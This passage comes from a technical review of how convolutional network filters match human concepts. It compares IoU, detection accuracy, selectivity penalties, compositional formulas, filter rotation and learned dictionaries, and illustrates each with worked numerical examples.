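The average runs over the filters in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α discourages selective filters and a positive α encourages them. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

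For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

Accuracy improved by two points when the filters were less selective, and selectivity could fall to a third of its normal level without reducing accuracy. Accuracy fell further only when selectivity dropped to 0.10 or below. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but average selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. A VGG-16 lost half a point when its selectivity fell by a factor of five.

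Encouraging selectivity significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalised networks might have shifted their selectivity from single filters to combinations of filters, where the penalty doesn't apply. To check, Leavitt and Morcos compared them with ordinary networks using a measure that ignores rotations of a layer, and found real differences. They also searched each layer for the most selective combination of filters. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. This exception is unsurprising, since the network has to separate the classes somewhere before its output.

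So class-selective filters are not necessary for high accuracy, at least in these networks. An ordinary AlexNet does depend on its bed filter to recognize youth hostels and bedrooms, but a differently trained network could recognize them another way.

The experiment's implications for filters that match concepts are less clear, because Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity and didn't measure overlap. A filter's selectivity can fall almost to zero without changing its overlap with a concept. Suppose the fur detector has average responses of 1.0 to furry animals and 0.1 to everything else, and training raises all its responses by 10. The averages become 11.0 and 10.1, and its selectivity drops from 0.43 to 0.03. But the order of its responses stays the same, so the strongest 0.5% are in the same places and its IoU with fur doesn't change. The next layer can cancel the extra 10 with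 its added constants. The changes in the penalised networks can't be explained by such shifts alone, because the comparison with ordinary networks also ignores added constants and still showed differences. But some of their filters could match concepts better than their selectivity suggests, and running Network Dissection on them would show whether they do.

### Measuring damage on the concept itself

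Accuracy on the 365 classes of Places is only an indirect test of whether a network uses a concept. A filter for wheels could contribute a little to dozens of classes, so that removing it never causes a large drop in any of them. Leavitt and Morcos outline a more direct test in their position paper on interpretability research. If a network relies on single filters that detect a feature, such as curves, then removing one of them should lower accuracy on pictures that contain the feature, in proportion to how selective the filter is. If the network instead relies on combinations of filters, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing any one filter.

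To run this test with overlap scores, a researcher would remove each conv5 filter and measure, for each concept, how much more accuracy falls on pictures that contain the concept than on pictures that don't. Correlating that difference with the filters' IoU for the concept would give one correlation per concept, as in Fong and Vedaldi's test of concept weights, but using how much the network depends on each filter instead of how much the probe does. Where possible, the comparison should be between pictures of the same class, such as bedrooms with and without a visible lamp, because classes that contain a concept might be more or less sensitive than other classes to the removal of any filter.

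## Would another score, or another unit than the filter, change the answer?

A different score would probably change little in Fong and Vedaldi's test, because it compares a layer's filters on one concept at a time. A different score could change more in studies that judge each filter by its best match, such as those that correlate overlap with the effect of removing the filter. Replacing the filters with other directions in the same layer changes both the weights and the scores, even though the layer still holds the same information.

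### Precision, recall and overlap

A filter's precision is the share of its mask that lies on the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept that its mask covers. IoU is high only if both are high. Network Dissection's masks have a fixed size, so precision and recall can't both be high for very large or very small concepts.

Suppose the labelled images contain 100,000 pixels and each of three invented filters has a mask of 500:

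| Filter | Concept | Pixels with the concept | Overlap | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sky | 5,000 | 450 | 90% | 9% | 0.09 |
| B | cat | 400 | 150 | 30% | 38% | 0.20 |
| C | doorknob | 25 | 25 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

Filter A has the highest precision, filter C the highest recall and filter B the highest IoU. Almost all of filter A's mask lies on sky, but the sky covers ten times the mask's area, so A's IoU is less than half of B's. Filter C's mask covers every doorknob, and C counts as a doorknob detector under the 0.04 rule, although 95% of its mask lies on other things.

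These disagreements arise because the three filters have different concepts. For a single concept and masks of equal size, precision, recall and IoU all rise with the number of overlapping pixels, so they rank the filters in the same order. Fong and Vedaldi's test is close to this case, although masks can differ in size on the images that contain a given concept. The scores are more likely to disagree in the removal studies, because those studies use each filter's highest IoU with any concept. A sky filter can then rank below a cat filter just because the sky is large.

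### Describing filters by formulas

A low IoU can also mean that no single label fits. For example, filter 66 in AlexNet's conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. Suppose horses, sheep and cows each cover 100 pixels and the filter's mask covers 300, with 80 on each kind of animal. The filter's IoU with "horse" is then 80 / 320, or 0.25, while its IoU with "horse or sheep or cow" is 240 / 360, or 0.67.

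In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for such combinations automatically. They joined Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the formula with the highest IoU for each filter. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which starts from the best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

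They applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one filter "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The filter evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

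Some of the rise in IoU is automatic because the search keeps short formulas as candidates, so allowing longer ones cannot lower the best score, even for a filter that responds to nothing in particular. Mu and Andreas therefore also inspected 128 randomly chosen filters by eye. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the images had an obvious connection even though the words in the formula did not. For example, "cradle or autobus or fire escape" described a filter for vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

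Beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a low-scoring combination that would have scored high after another step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best formula. For each partial formula, the method computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and discards the formula if that limit is below a score that another formula is already guaranteed to reach. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per filter, roughly as long as the original beam search.

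With formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of filters in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. For the affected filters, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet. An imperfect search can therefore give a filter the wrong description, but it is unlikely to distort a correlation between IoU and weight much.

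### Accuracy while a filter is active

Mu and Andreas also tested whether IoU correlates with accuracy. For each filter, they measured how often the network correctly classified the images on which the filter fired. Across filters, the correlation between this accuracy and the IoU of the filter's formula was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

In a language task, the correlation between IoU and accuracy reversed sign, to −0.60. The network classified the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Mu and Andreas described its neurons by formulas about words, parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences. One well-described neuron made "contradiction" more likely when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second didn't, a shortcut that often fails. A neuron that fits a simple rule about words is likely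 to encode a shortcut, since the task requires more than such rules. So whether a high IoU goes with good performance depends on which concepts are on the list.

Neither correlation measures the effect of removing a filter, because Mu and Andreas didn't switch anything off. Accuracy while a filter is active depends heavily on which images activate it. Suppose one filter fires on 100 pictures of bowling alleys, which are easy to recognise, and the network gets 90 right with the filter and 89 without it. Another filter fires on 100 pictures of cluttered rooms, and the network gets 50 right with the filter and 35 without it. The bowling-alley filter has much higher accuracy while active, but removing the other filter lowers accuracy 15 times as much.

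In a further experiment, Mu and Andreas intervened on the pictures rather than the filters. The layer they studied connects directly to the classes, so each filter has one weight per class. They used those weights and the formulas to choose patches to paste into a picture, and the network's predictions changed in the expected direction. This is better evidence that a filter's concept and its class weight are related. But a pasted patch changes the responses of many filters, so the experiment can't isolate the contribution of one.

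Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, replaced IoU with detection accuracy, which does not depend on how much of the concept a filter covers. It is the fraction of images containing the concept in which the filter fires somewhere on the concept. This is a form of recall that counts images instead of pixels.

They compared both scores with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on two sets of images for each filter: those where the filter fires *and* the concept is present, and those where at least one of these is true. The correlations across filters were:

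| Filter's label | Images | IoU | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | both conditions | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Formula of three concepts | both conditions | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Formula of three concepts | at least one condition | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Detection accuracy correlates more strongly in every row, and the gap is largest for single concepts. Makinwa and colleagues take this as a sign that detection accuracy better reflects how concepts contribute to correct predictions. But the distinctiveness of some scenes could also explain it. Their concepts included 468 types of scene, and the network's task was to recognise scenes. A scene with a distinctive look would be easy for a filter to detect across many pictures and easy for the network to classify, whether or not the network depended on that filter. Like Mu and Andreas, they removed no filters, so they did not test for that dependence.

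Still, their result shows that the choice of score can matter a lot. With the same filters, labels and images, one score suggests almost no relationship with accuracy, while the other suggests a fairly strong one.

### Responses below the threshold

Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses, but the next layer receives all of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a filter's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They removed the filters of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the accuracy and the loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then added up the absolute changes.

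| Images, from the most activating down | Share of the effect, all layers | Share in the first layer | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The top images matter more than average, especially in late layers, but most of a filter's effect comes from other images. The table makes Network Dissection look somewhat worse than it is, for two reasons. It counts tiny changes in full even when they cancel out, and weakly activating images produce many such changes. It also counts whole images, while Network Dissection counts positions within images. A late layer of ResNet-50 has 49 positions per image, so the strongest 0.5% of positions could be spread over almost a quarter of the images.

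A filter's weaker responses can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 filter responds most strongly to snow and skiing but also responds, at lower levels, to dogs and similar animals, which a label based on the top images would miss.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a filter by a weighted sum of concepts. This is close to Fong's idea of reversing Net2Vec, except that it predicts one number per image instead of a map. The predicted response is

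w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

where P is the probability that the concept appears in the image, as estimated by SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The method fits the weights to the filter's responses over the full range, then narrows the list to at most ten concepts. For the snow filter, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. These weights belong to concepts, so they are not concept weights in the sense of a probe, which belong to filters.

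To test the descriptions, they used a second SigLIP model to predict each filter's response to new images from the description alone. For the last layers of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and real responses averaged 0.12 with Network Dissection's labels and 0.38 with the weighted sums. They also replaced the real responses in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where a constant average response scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, Network Dissection's labels scored 0.02 and the weighted sums 0.07. So even the weighted sums capture little of what these filters contribute to the network's output.

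La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, kept the formulas and IoU but divided each filter's responses into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best formula for each. In a ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and fell steadily to 0.09 in the strongest.

The high score in the weakest range is misleading because large areas overlap by chance. If a mask covers 40% of the pixels and an unrelated label covers 50%, they share about 20% and together cover 70%, which gives an IoU of 0.29. The formulas in that range were mostly combinations such as "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula for all five ranges in untrained networks. Of 128 filters, 93% had such a default formula in the weakest range and 37% in the next, but almost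 none did in the three strongest.

Between the extremes, responses often became more specific as they got stronger. Weak responses might cover buildings and sky, while strong ones might cover a particular object in front of them. Other filters switched between unrelated things, as the snow filter does. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of filters responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest responses alone. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which concepts are related.

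The AlexNet correlation between weight and overlap describes only strong responses, because both measures use only the thresholded maps. A score that covers the full range of responses would need a probe that covers it too.

### Which scores pass basic checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* offers some help in choosing such a score. One of its two checks deletes half of a concept's labels, and the other adds wrong ones until there are twice as many. A small example shows why both are needed. A filter fires on the two dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures, and on none of the others:

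| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and recall can't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog". Only IoU picks out "pet". (The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the filter's activity.)

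Of 18 scores, five fell in more than 90% of cases in every version of both checks: Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC. Cosine similarity resembles Pearson's correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

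The researchers also scored right and wrong labels for units whose concept they already knew, such as the output unit for a class. In the last column, 1 means that every right label scored higher than every wrong one, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Picking out known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
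| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in average response | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Most failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 100,000 images and a filter picks out exactly those. Deleting half the labels lowers the filter's IoU from 1 to 0.5. Its AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.9997, because the 50 images that lost their label are few compared with the 99,900 that never had one. Detection accuracy wasn't among the 18 scores, but it is a form of recall, so it probably has the same weakness when labels are too narrow.

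IoU does reasonably well on these checks, but passing them is only a minimum requirement. Pearson's correlation was better than IoU at picking out known concepts, probably because it needs no threshold. A repeat of the AlexNet test could use it as a second score, together with probes trained on the full responses. But the correlation is very close to a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so it would need the same controls as IoU.

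### Rotating the filters

All of these scores are computed for single filters. Bau and colleagues tested whether a single filter is easier to interpret than a random combination of filters. Based on earlier research, they started by assuming that the two are equally easy to interpret. If so, a filter that detects dogs would be just one of many directions in the layer that happen to match a concept.

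Rotation is easiest to follow with two filters, one for dogs and one for buses. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

m₁ = 0.71 · dog + 0.71 · bus
m₂ = 0.71 · bus − 0.71 · dog

A dog that produced a response of 8 in the dog filter now produces 5.7 in m₁ and −5.7 in m₂. A bus that produced 8 in the bus filter now produces 5.7 in both mixtures. So m₁ responds equally to dogs and buses, and matches neither concept well. The mixing loses no information, because 0.71 · (m₁ − m₂) recovers the dog filter's response.

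The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet's conv5 mixed all 256 filters in this way. The layer lost 80% of its distinct concept detectors, but a network that undoes the rotation before continuing has exactly the same accuracy as the original. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in both networks they rotated.

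The filters match concepts unusually well compared with other directions in their layer. This is probably because AlexNet applies the ReLU to each filter separately, which favors keeping useful patterns on separate filters during training. The rotated mixtures lack this advantage because the rotation comes after the ReLU.

Concept weights change with the rotation too. Suppose a linear probe on the full responses gives the dog filter a weight of 1.5 and the bus filter a weight of 0. After the rotation, weights of 1.06 for m₁ and −1.06 for m₂ produce the same predictions. The largest weight falls from 1.5 to 1.06, and the best IoU also falls because about half of m₁'s mask now lies on buses. When a rotation mixes 256 filters, a weight of 1.5 on one filter becomes 256 weights with a typical size of 0.09.

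Concept weights and overlap scores therefore depend on which axes are measured, while accuracy is a property of the whole network. A layer can lose most of its concept detectors without losing accuracy, so a network that performs well may have no filter with both a large weight and a clear meaning. A correlation found among AlexNet's filters also might not hold for another set of axes in the same layer, even though every probe could do equally well on both sets.

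### Learned dictionaries

Random mixtures of filters match human concepts less well than single filters do, but carefully chosen mixtures may match them better. The argument for this starts from the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more patterns than it has filters, so some patterns must share filters. Dictionary learning tries to separate these patterns by searching for a set of directions, or dictionary elements, such that adding a few of them together reproduces the layer's responses to any image.

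Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared filters with dictionary elements in experiments with 481 people. For each of 80 filters from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16, they collected the 300 images that activated the filter most and learned ten elements from the whole layer's responses to those images. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative amounts of any filter or element. They then paired each filter with the element that was most often the strongest on its 300 images.

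Participants took the test that the MIS is based on. In the first experiment, on ResNet-50, they were right 78.8% of the time for filters and 83.5% for dictionary elements.

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues made it harder to succeed just by ruling out the wrong image, by choosing weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories. The gap between filters and elements widened from about five points to nine, with filters at 76.2% and elements at 85.1%. For VGG-16, with the same control, the figures were 77.1% for filters and 81.5% for elements.

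The advantage of elements over filters grew with depth. Elements from deeper layers were easier to interpret, and the correlation between depth and interpretability was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For filters, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Studying only filters can therefore understate how interpretable the later layers are.

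Colin and colleagues also measured how much each unit contributed to the network's decisions, by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the class score to that activation. Elements and filters did not differ significantly in ResNet-50, and the elements were slightly more important in VGG-16. The elements thus mattered about as much as the filters, although people found them clearly easier to interpret. These comparisons use averages, so they don't show whether the most important elements are also the easiest to interpret.

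The elements also had an advantage, because the method learned each one from a few hundred images that already had something in common. Elements learned from a layer's responses to all kinds of images might be harder to interpret, and Colin and colleagues leave that test to future research.

The elements typically combined many filters. On a scale where 1 means that an element uses one filter and 0 means that it uses all of them equally, the average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 filters, an element spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over 86 would score about 0.45. Colin and colleagues take ResNet-50's lower average as a sign of more superposition. That could explain why people found ResNet-50 more interpretable than VGG-16 when they judged elements, but not when they judged filters.

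Changing the unit also changes what "weight" can mean. A probe can give each element a concept weight, and a researcher can measure the effect of removing an element by subtracting it from the layer's responses. But an element has no parameters of its own in the network, so it has no kernel norm. The length of its direction can't replace the norm, because doubling that length and halving the amounts leaves the element's contribution to the responses the same.

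Zimmermann and colleagues found less benefit from a different kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's responses as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the responses from that list. In an exploratory analysis, they found no systematic difference in MIS between a layer's original units and the features of two types of sparse autoencoder.

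The two results may be compatible. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorisation partly because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings, so the methods may find elements of different quality. The MIS also simulates the original version of the human test, in which the weak examples can come from unrelated categories. In ResNet-50, dictionary elements had only about half the advantage in that version. Running the MIS on Colin and colleagues' elements, with matched weak examples, would help separate these explanations.

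### Accuracy and interpretability across networks

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared 835 whole networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet, an old and fairly inaccurate network, had the highest average. When a ResNet-50 was trained, its MIS declined after the first pass through the training data while its accuracy kept improving.

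The averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from the least interpretable units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network. Networks with low averages had more units near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A lower average therefore doesn't mean that a network lacks clear concept detectors.

A trend between networks can't show that more interpretable filters are less useful, because all the filters in a network share the same accuracy value. Suppose a network with 70% accuracy has three filters with MIS values of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively. A second network, with 85% accuracy, has filters with MIS values of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and removing them lowers accuracy by the same amounts. The more accurate network has the lower average MIS, but in both networks, removing the most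 interpretable filter lowers accuracy the most.

The 835 networks also differ in architecture, size and training data, any of which could affect accuracy and interpretability separately. The −0.5 correlation across these networks doesn't contradict Mu and Andreas's positive correlation of 0.31, which compares filters within one ResNet-18. The choice of unit could also change the trend between networks. On the MIS, computed on single units, VGG-16 scores slightly higher than the more accurate ResNet-50 (0.89 against 0.87), but Colin and colleagues' participants found ResNet-50's dictionary elements easier to interpret than VGG-16's.
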